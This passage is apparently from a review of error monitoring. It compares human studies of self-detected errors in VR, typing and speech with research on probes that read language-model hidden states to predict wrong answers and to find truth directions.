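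Seeing the avatar fail wasn't enough to produce this wave. Nine participants came back two weeks later and watched recordings of their own sessions, counting the errors. The errors in the recordings lowered the voltage at the front of the head by 2.4 microvolts after about 300 milliseconds, much as in van Schie's experiment. In the original session, these nine people's own errors had lowered it by 4.7 microvolts. The avatar's errors had left it unchanged but had lowered the voltage at the back of the head by 3.8 microvolts. The brain's response to an avatar's error depended on whether the viewer was acting at the time.

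It's less clear that the wave at the back of the head is a response to error. Every avatar error was also a mismatch between what the participants did and what they saw. Separating the two would have required trials in which the real hand made an error but the avatar's hand moved correctly. If those trials had produced the same wave, it would be a response to the mismatch, regardless of which hand was correct.

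It is also unclear whether the wave and the ERN have separate origins. Padrao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the equipment seemed to malfunction after correct responses. That study found a similar wave, starting at about 250 milliseconds, and traced part of it to the medial frontal cortex, where the ERN arises. *EEG signature of breaks in embodiment in VR* (2023) also reports an ERN, a Pe and an N400 after disruptions of an avatar. But its "ERN" was strongest at the back of the head and its "N400" further forward, the reverse of what Padrao and colleagues found. Researchers assign these names largely by timing and shape, so two waves with the same name may not come from the same process.

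### Software that inserts and corrects typing errors

In a 2010 experiment, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy words while software sometimes changed what appeared on the screen. The software inserted errors into words the typists had typed correctly and silently corrected some of the errors they had made.

| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | Typing slowed afterwards | What typists tended to report |
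|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No | Correct |
| Error | Error | Yes | Error |
| Error | Correct word | Yes | Correct |
| Correct word | Error | No | Error |

The typists' speed depended on which keys they had pressed, while their reports mostly matched what they saw on the screen. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors. In the model they published the next year, an inner loop controls the keystrokes and detects when one is wrong, and an outer loop chooses the words and reads the result to check it.

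The typists' reports didn't follow the screen completely. When they could also answer that the computer had changed the word, they caught a good proportion of the changes. Pinet and Nozari take this as evidence that internal information can override what a person sees. They also describe a similar speech experiment by Andreas Lind and colleagues (2014). Participants named the colours of words and sometimes heard their own voice say a different word, such as "grey" in place of "green". With the shortest delays, they accepted the substitute as their own on 68% of trials. People's reports of their errors can therefore come largely from reading or hearing the output, even if they had better information when they acted.

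The slowing is harder to reconcile with the virtual-reality results. Padrao's participants took 262 milliseconds to respond after a correct trial, 270 after their own error and 292 after an avatar error. They slowed most after errors they hadn't made, whereas typists didn't slow at all after inserted errors. Surprise may explain the difference. The avatar didn't follow the participant's movement on only 5% of trials, and participants knew the error wasn't theirs, while typists usually took an inserted error for their own. Rare and startling events can slow people even when nobody has made a mistake, so slowing alone is weak evidence that someone has detected their own error.

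### Typing without seeing the result

Pinet and Nozari removed the external information altogether. Sixteen fast typists listened to 352 words and typed each one within about two seconds. For half of the words, they saw the letters as they typed. For the other half, the letters stayed hidden until the typists had said whether they had made a mistake.

| | Letters visible | Letters hidden |
|---|---|---|
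| Errors corrected | 42% | 9% |
| Errors reported when asked | Not asked | 54% |
| ERN | None clear | Present, even for errors that typists didn't report |
| Pe | Present | Present only for errors that typists reported |

Hiding the letters hurt correction much more than it seems to have hurt awareness. The d′ of typists' corrections fell from 2.06 to 0.89, so greater reluctance to press backspace doesn't explain the decline. But they could still report over half of their errors, and they wrongly reported only 4% of correct words. To correct a typing error, a person has to know where it is, which is hard to work out without seeing the word. The short time limit must also have contributed. Pinet and Nozari cite another study in which typists who couldn't see their text corrected 60% of their errors when they had no deadline and were told to fix every mistake.

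Pinet and Nozari were surprised that the ERN was missing when typists could see the letters. Awareness and correction usually go with a larger ERN, and typists corrected far more errors in that condition. Pinet and Nozari suggest that people rely less on internal monitoring when they can read the screen. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the study was small and didn't directly compare the brain responses in the two conditions.

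When a hidden word appeared, the FRN was about the same size for errors the typists had just reported and errors they had missed. This does not fit the learning account well, because seeing an error they already knew about should produce little prediction error. Between 500 and 700 milliseconds, a later positive wave was larger for missed errors than for reported ones, though the evidence was marginal (p = 0.06). If this difference is real, the brain first registers what the screen shows and only afterwards takes account of what the person had already noticed.

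### Do speakers catch errors by listening to themselves?

Speakers can interrupt themselves within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an error, too soon to have heard it, and they still detect many of their errors when loud noise drowns out their voice. They must therefore have some internal check, but psychologists disagree about what it is.

Willem Levelt proposed in the 1980s that speakers understand their own speech in the way they understand other people's. They hear what they say, and their comprehension system also receives the planned words before they say them aloud. Roelofs (2020) defends a version of this view in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*. One piece of evidence comes from people who silently searched the names of pictures for a particular speech sound. Their speed depended on how far the sound was from the point at which a listener could have identified the word, as if they were listening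 to an inner voice. This distance didn't affect how quickly they named the pictures aloud.

Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed the main alternative in 2011, which is also the subject of Nozari's dissertation from that year, *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* They adapted response conflict from flanker tasks. In their model, a picture of a cat activates features such as "feline", which activate words, which in turn activate speech sounds. At each stage the model selects the most active candidate and measures how close the second most active one is. If "cat" has an activation of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, there is little conflict. If they have 0.50 and 0.45, the model flags a probable error without identifying the right word. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* compares this to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any knowledge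 of what a fire is.

The two theories make different predictions about people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. If speakers monitor themselves through comprehension, patients who understand speech poorly should also miss their own errors. If speakers monitor production, error detection should depend on how well the production system works. In a damaged system, several words may be almost equally active even when the speaker says the right one, so conflict between words no longer distinguishes errors from correct speech.

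Nozari's results favoured the view that error detection depends on production. Patients' ability to detect their own errors correlated strongly with their production skills and not significantly with their comprehension. Among 29 patients, the strength of the links between meanings and words predicted who would catch errors of meaning, and the strength of the links between words and sounds predicted who would catch errors of sound. Later studies of 62 children and of 20 bilinguals speaking their second language also linked production skill to the detection of wrong words.

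Roelofs replies that a different study, of 48 patients, found that comprehension and self-monitoring were correlated. Roelofs also objects that Nozari and colleagues counted an error as detected when a patient said something like "dog ... no", which patients could have said after hearing themselves say the wrong word. This second objection has some force, but listening alone wouldn't easily explain why detecting each kind of error depended on a different part of the production system.

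Individual patients show that understanding others and monitoring one's own speech can each be impaired without the other. Roelofs describes one patient who couldn't identify everyday sounds such as typing or a cow mooing but still monitored her own speech well. Another understood speech well but was poor at noticing his own errors, and therapy improved his monitoring without improving his naming of pictures. These cases rule out the simplest form of Levelt's theory, in which the two abilities are the same, but are consistent with Roelofs's version. In his version, the production system sends its output directly to the comprehension system, and a separate process compares the word the speaker chose with the word the comprehension system recognised. Damage to hearing could therefore leave the direct route intact, and damage to the comparison process could leave comprehension intact. However,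 this version is so flexible that almost any combination of abilities in a patient would fit it.

Nozari objects to the comparison because it needs two copies of each word, one for speaking and one for understanding, and there is no good evidence that the brain keeps both. Patients also often reject a word without being able to replace it. In one study, these rejections were much more common for errors of meaning (38%) than for errors of sound (8%). A speaker who can't produce the right word may have no target to compare the wrong one with, but could still register conflict.

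Brain imaging hasn't settled the matter. Hanna Gauvin and colleagues had people recite tongue twisters while noise masked their voices, or listen to someone else recite them. Errors in both conditions activated the anterior cingulate cortex and other frontal areas. Gauvin's team took this as support for conflict monitoring, while Roelofs argues that any monitor could send its error signal to these areas. The patient evidence somewhat favours the production account for errors that speakers catch internally. Both sides agree that speakers also catch errors by listening to themselves, and Nozari doubts that any single mechanism could do all the monitoring that conversation requires.

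### Predictions for a system that reads and writes

Applied to any system that both reads and writes text, the two theories would lead to different expectations:

| | Monitoring by comprehension | Monitoring of production |
|---|---|---|
| When a signal appears | After the system has processed the wrong word as input | While the system is choosing the word |
| What predicts success on its own errors | How well it judges other people's text | How clearly its production process separates right from wrong options |
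| Inserted errors | Caught as easily as its own errors with the same wording | No signal from the choice, because the system made none |
| Errors made without hesitation | Caught if the result conflicts with what the system knows | Missed |

Roelofs's version adds a comparison with the word the system meant to write. Such a system could catch an inserted error because the inserted word would differ from the one it had chosen. But it would miss an error that came from a false belief, since what it meant and what it wrote would agree.

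A language model doesn't fit neatly into either column, because it computes next-token probabilities both when writing and when reading. Suppose it gives "Sydney" 48% and "Canberra" 46%, and greedy decoding picks "Sydney". The near-tie is a form of conflict, and it would exist even if a user had typed "Sydney". Random sampling can also pick an unlikely wrong token when there is little conflict, and then the model could detect the error only by reading that token.

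## Can hidden states reveal a mistake the model has just made?

A model's error could leave evidence in its hidden states while the model is choosing a wrong token, or after it has read that token back as input. Researchers have looked for evidence at both points by training probes on answers that models generated themselves. These probes often predict which answers are wrong, but it is harder to show that they detect the error itself rather than something that tends to come with it, such as a difficult question or a long answer.

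### Training a probe on a model's own errors

Most studies follow much the same procedure. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used competition mathematics problems:

1. The model writes a step-by-step solution to each of 100 problems, using greedy decoding.
2. A script compares each final answer with the reference answer and labels the solution right or wrong.
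3. The researchers run the model over each problem and its solution, and save the hidden state over the last token at several layers.
4. They train a probe on these hidden states and labels, and keep the layer that works best.
5. They test the probe on the model's solutions to 200 new problems.

The probe in step 4 is a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state into a probability of error:

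$$p(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that wrong solutions get probabilities near 1 and right ones near 0. The model made all the errors itself, and when it rereads a solution, its hidden states are almost exactly the same as when it wrote the solution.

The probe must be tested on problems it was not trained on. If the training and test sets contain different solutions to the same problem, the probe can do well by recognising the problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

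### Where the signal is strongest

The choice of token in step 3 also matters. Orgad and colleagues compared several positions in the free-form replies of four models. For two of the models, on trivia, pronoun and mathematics questions, probes at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82, while probes on the last token of the key answer word had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. Moving the probe from the reply's last token to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92 for a Mistral model on mathematics, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for a Llama 3 model on trivia.

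The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the reply went on, and peaked at the answer. The early signal can't be a response to the error, because the model hasn't made one yet. It may reflect how likely the model is to get the question right, while the hidden state at the answer can also reflect which answer the model gave.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one of their ten datasets usually did better than chance on the others. But in most of these cases, the probes did no better than a simple score based on the probabilities the model had given its own tokens. They beat that score mainly when the two datasets called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

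They also used the probe to pick one of 30 sampled answers to each question. The probe can't do this by detecting how hard the question is, because all 30 answers are to the same question. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions. Those large gains came partly from how the questions were grouped, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, almost any other way of choosing will do better than picking that answer. The overall improvement is better evidence that the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones.

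### Predicting errors in addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied a simpler task in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 sums such as "327+471=" and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the answer. One probe estimated the first digit the model was about to write, and another estimated the correct first digit. If the first probe gives 8 and the second gives 7, for example, the disagreement predicts an error.

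In the later layers, each probe was more than 90% accurate, even though the model's answer was wrong in half the cases. Most of the error detectors that Sun and colleagues built were also more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second probe might have been doing the addition itself, since the hidden state also contains the numbers to be added. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer. These identified the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct sum worked well only in later layers. This suggests that the model had computed at least part of the right answer, though later layers might just hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model gave a wrong answer, a probe on its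 last layer still identified the right one 74% of the time.

The method also worked on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues kept the problems that needed only addition and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate, and detectors trained only on plain sums reached about 85%. The team then had the model redo the steps that a detector flagged, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were correct. With the best prompts, the model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the correct ones unchanged.

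A signal at the equals sign appears while the model is choosing its answer, as a theory of production monitoring would predict. The signal comes before the wrong digit, so it is a forecast of an error and would miss a slip caused by randomly sampling a wrong digit. The evidence covers small models and mostly the first digit of a sum, so it doesn't establish that the same method works when there is no simple calculation to check.

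### Errors in longer reasoning

Yuan and colleagues reported the strongest result for longer solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on the 200 new problems. The AUROC was 0.82 for checking whether five sampled solutions agreed and 0.67 for asking the model to rate its own confidence. Those ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 when the model was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

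The results varied widely across models:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC on the 100 training problems (cross-validated) | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
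| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | Not reported |

Cross-validation means training on four fifths of the problems, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every problem has been in the test set. Yuan and colleagues chose the best layer by the same measure, so those figures are somewhat inflated. The smallest model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on new problems.

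It is also odd that the 72-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Solutions had a limit of 512 tokens, and if this cut many of them short, the probe could have scored well by recognising unfinished solutions. Kirin found in a test on GSM8K that many of the answers first counted as errors were unfinished. With a limit of 224 tokens, only 60.6% of a model's answers counted as correct, but with 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct.

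Yuan and colleagues also tested the probe on the hidden state from the first step alone, where it had an AUROC of 0.79. They compare this with a classifier that counted words in the first step, which reached 0.59, and argue that the model conceals its errors. But the first-step result comes from 89 solutions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. On that same sample, the probe reached only 0.80 with the full solution, well below the main result of 0.95. A classifier that counts words is also a weak test of whether errors are visible in the text. In one of their examples, the model multiplied a farm's daily milk by 30 to get a week's supply and gave its answer full confidence, but anyone who checked the working could see the mistake.

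To control for difficulty, the team sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both. Wrong solutions got higher error scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations in the four models they tabulate. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. In DeepSeek's reasoning model, which had 14 usable problems, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones. So the signal within a problem may be real, but it looks much weaker than an AUROC of 0.95 would suggest.

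### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the error signal to improve the answers of the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. They first removed part of the hidden state along the probe's error direction, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on how much they removed.

Next they sampled up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 samples from the 3B model, this method got 62% of problems right, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for choosing the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of problems, so the probe often failed to pick a correct solution when there was one.

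In the third attempt, they asked the models to revise their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only the solutions known to be wrong, as perfect error detection would allow, raised it by just 1 point, so the problem was mostly the revision.

Finally, the team tried activation patching, blending hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. With an equal blend, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero and its output became incoherent.

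Yuan and colleagues concluded from these failures that the signal is diagnostic but doesn't affect the model's reasoning, which goes further than the evidence. Hidden states from one solution may not fit the text of another, so patching could break the output whether or not the model uses an error signal. In the same set of tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although on few problems. A later section covers better-controlled experiments on whether models use such signals.

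### Could the probe be recognising hard questions?

Probes can predict wrong answers without seeing them, much as a teacher can by knowing which exam questions are hard. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took hidden states from six models after they had read a question but before they had written anything. On trivia questions, the probes predicted whether the answer would be right with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83. A classifier given only the question's text did about as well, at 0.76 to 0.85.

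The probes picked up more than general difficulty, though. On questions about which country a city is in, the trivia probes reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, while the text classifiers fell to 0.66 to 0.71. The hidden states apparently reflected what each model knew. On GSM8K, the trivia probes had almost no predictive value, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60.

How well a question's wording predicts whether a model will answer correctly depends on the subject. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the question text had an AUROC of 0.74 on a mixed set of reasoning tasks but 0.53 on medical exam questions. Getting a medical question right depends more on knowing the relevant fact.

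A detector can achieve a high AUROC by tracking how difficult each problem is, without detecting errors. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, then attempts a hard problem ten times and gets one right. The detector gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, 81 pair a right answer to the easy problem with a wrong answer to the hard one, and the detector ranks these correctly. It ranks one pair incorrectly. In the other 18, both answers are to the same problem, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the detector has no information about any attempt beyond the difficulty of the problem.

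Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUROC within problems is 0.5 and the AUROC between problems is 81/82. Many studies collect only one answer per problem, so λ is 0 and the result can't show whether the probe detects anything about the individual attempt.

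Bulut analysed 192,000 solutions from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model and found that a measure of problem difficulty alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.87. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.85 across all problems but 0.50, or chance level, when comparing solutions to the same problem. These results concern the early part of a solution, so they don't rule out a signal that appears after the mistake.

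Kirin found some evidence of an early signal of success that doesn't just reflect a question's difficulty. The experiment used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. Before the model had stated any answer, a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.76. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. But when Kirin controlled for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. The comparison used 73 pairs, so the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

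A language model that Kirin trained to predict success from the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe, so even the probe's result doesn't show that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. On GSM8K, the comparison within questions was inconclusive.

### Length and finding the wrong step

Longer solutions go wrong more often, so length also helps predict mistakes. In Kirin's GSM8K test, length alone had an AUROC of 0.69, length with token probabilities reached 0.73, and hidden states alone reached 0.75. Combining all three gave 0.80, so the hidden states added some information, but much less than their own score might suggest.

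Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with far more data than Yuan and colleagues. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 margin the team had set in advance as meaningful. After the team controlled for length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.73 and 0.72, so the hidden states still had predictive value.

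They also examined which errors the probe missed. To find out how a solution had gone wrong, they had the model continue it from many points, usually 8 or 16 times from each. If nearly every continuation fails even from the start, the problem is probably too hard for the model. If continuations succeed until a certain step and fail after it, that step ruined the solution. In other cases, the model could still have recovered at the end.

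| How the solution failed | Errors missed, 4B model | Errors missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| The model could rarely or never solve the problem | 72% | 80% |
| One step made the solution unrecoverable | 71% | 81% |
| The solution was still recoverable | 49% | 47% |

The probe counted as missing an error if it gave a wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being right. Most solutions were right, so even a well-calibrated probe would rarely go below 50%. A higher threshold would catch more errors but also flag more correct solutions. The probe missed nearly half of the recoverable failures, which are the closest to slips because the model can often get them right on another attempt. It missed a much larger share of the errors that another attempt from the same point wouldn't fix.

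This pattern depends on how researchers train the probe. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but labelled wrong solutions with the success rates of their continuations. This probe tended to score ruined solutions lower than recoverable ones, the reverse of the original probe's ranking. The hidden states therefore contain information that a probe trained only on final answers may not use well.

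An overseer would also want to know where a solution went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues compared probes with a rule based only on the solution's length. The step that ruins a solution typically comes 70% to 75% of the way through, so the rule always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the length. For the 4B model, the rule's pick was within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained specifically to find the step was that close 46.3% of the time and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs.

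The hidden states may still contain the information. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. The labels were also noisy, because a few continuations give only a rough estimate of whether a solution is recoverable. For about half of the solutions, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one.

### How much does the output already reveal?

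Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe on hidden states improves an error detector that already uses the question, the answer, its length and format, the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and the agreement between repeated samples. They tested this on a Qwen model and a Llama model.

| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Everything else | Both together |
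|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers, Qwen | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Recalling identifiers, Llama | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 |

In the recall task, the models had to name the catalogue identifier for a described cyberattack technique or software weakness. The hidden states had their highest AUROCs on this task but added only 0.002 to 0.004 to the comparison detector's AUROC, compared with 0.028 and 0.039 on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. The gains on recall were smaller partly because the comparison detector was already close to perfect there. In all four cases, the hidden states closed about 14% to 17% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

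The recall task also shows that a probe can appear to detect errors when it is only picking up the wording of an answer. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that didn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as correct. For the Qwen model, a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test sets, so the classifier may have learned which ones were made up. A probe over those tokens could do the same, and Li and colleagues caution that their data don't show how well detection would work on unfamiliar identifiers.

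Even a small gain from a probe can be useful, because repeated sampling takes several times as much computation as generating one answer, whereas a probe needs only the hidden states that the model computes anyway. But this efficiency is not evidence that the model has an internal error signal. If a detector without access to the hidden states does almost as well, a probe's high score is only weak evidence of such a signal.

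### Errors that the model repeats every time

Self-consistent errors, which a model makes repeatedly, are especially hard to detect. Many detectors rely on a model's answers varying when it is wrong. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, the spread is zero, just as when it always gives the right one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that several output-based detectors tracked the consistency of answers more closely than their correctness. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes the same failure for what it calls stubborn hallucinations. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that confidently repeated errors are also harder to detect in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it from left to right.

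Tan and colleagues measured how much worse detection is for self-consistent errors. For each of four models, they built two sets of answers to trivia and science questions. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and the errors in the other all varied. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROCs.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
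|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy could not detect self-consistent errors and sometimes did worse than guessing. That makes sense, because these errors by definition never varied in Tan's samples, while some correct answers did. Probes got worse but still did much better than chance. Orgad and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their probes, which reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 at recognising questions on which a model gives many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

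When probes do flag a self-consistent error, it isn't clear what they detect, since a false belief may involve no internal conflict. They might be responding to a type of question that the model tends to get wrong. The usual control can't rule this out, because it compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and here the model gives only the wrong one.

Tan and colleagues' partial remedy uses a second model. They have it read the question and the first model's answer, train a separate probe on its hidden states, and combine the two scores:

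$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

The weight on the second model, λ, is chosen by testing different values on separate data. The method works because models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions, a probe on its hidden states detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding hidden states from a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding those from Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.869 and the best value of λ, the weight on the second model, was 1, so the detector used only the larger model's hidden states. It was therefore detecting false statements written by another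 model rather than a model's own mistakes.

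## Do signals that flag false statements also flag the model's own mistakes?

The probes in the previous section were trained on models' own errors, so someone had to check every answer. True and false statements are easier to collect, because a script can generate thousands of them by pairing cities with right and wrong countries. If a model represents both kinds of falsehood in the same way, a probe trained on such statements should also detect the model's own wrong answers.

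Researchers have rarely tested directly whether signals that flag false statements also flag a model's own mistakes, and the results conflict. One probe for false statements flagged about a third of a model's wrong trivia answers and few of its right ones. In a smaller test, a direction that separated the true and false answers supplied by a benchmark failed to separate the model's own right and wrong answers to the same benchmark.

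### Finding a truth direction

Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands. A model reads three true statements, whose hidden states are (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three false ones, whose hidden states are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), and subtracting one from the other gives the truth direction:

$$\theta = (5, 2) - (2, 3) = (3, -1)$$

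To classify a new statement with hidden state h, the probe measures how far h lies along this direction from m, the midpoint between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \theta \cdot (h - m), \qquad m = (3.5,\ 2.5)$$

A statement at (5, 4) scores 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 3, so the probe labels it true. A statement at (2, 1) scores −3, so the probe labels it false.

The same numbers show how this probe could fail on the model's own answers. Suppose the model's right answers average (4, 2) and its wrong answers average (5, 5). A probe trained on these two groups could tell them apart. But the difference between them, (1, 3), is at right angles to the truth direction, (3, −1), so both averages score 2 on that direction and the statement-trained probe would tend to label both groups true. Researchers often compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same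 way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In an influential early study of such probes, published in 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states of true and false statements about six topics, such as cities and animals. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that this network failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark used a single direction instead of a network, and found that larger models represent truth in a more general way. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the direction from false to true for statements that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that it is smaller, but in the 70-billion-parameter version the two directions were the same.

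### Limits of truth directions

Later work has mostly examined where these directions fail. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, although success meant only an AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. The researchers also confirmed that the signal comes from the model's training, because probes on a model with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

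Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a truth probe handles negation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false sentences of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, so it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. It handled negation well in the middle layers. The N400 in Fischler's experiment was unaffected by "not", like the probe in layers 4 to 10.

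Probes can also do worse on harder versions of the task they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain the information, but in a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic equations with one operation did worse on equations with two, and worse again with three.

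Even a short instruction can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth directions in many layers were almost at right angles to those found without the question. But a change of format doesn't always make a probe much less accurate. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on raw text did almost as well on statements in a chat format as a probe trained in that format.

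These limits make it hard to tell why a probe fails on a model's own errors. The probe was trained on statements that stand alone, whereas the model's answers usually follow a question, often appear in a chat and may come after several steps of reasoning. Any of these differences could make the probe fail, even if it didn't matter who wrote the error.

Unfamiliar wording also weakens the signal. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, reversing the clause order or translating them into French and Spanish. On the original statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The probes generally separated true from false statements less well as the text became less probable to the model, and translation weakened the separation even when the text remained about as probable as before. Haller and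 colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, so the decline came from the hidden states rather than from applying old probes to new data. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model could answer correctly.

This limit probably matters more for text from users than for the model's own errors. A model mostly writes sentences to which it assigns high probability, so its mistakes tend to use familiar wording. This is an inference, because Haller and colleagues tested only supplied statements.

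A model may also have no knowledge of whether a statement is true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) invented places, medicines and words, and wrote statements about them, such as that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled these true or false. A probe with a third category, "neither", worked much better across 16 models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites.

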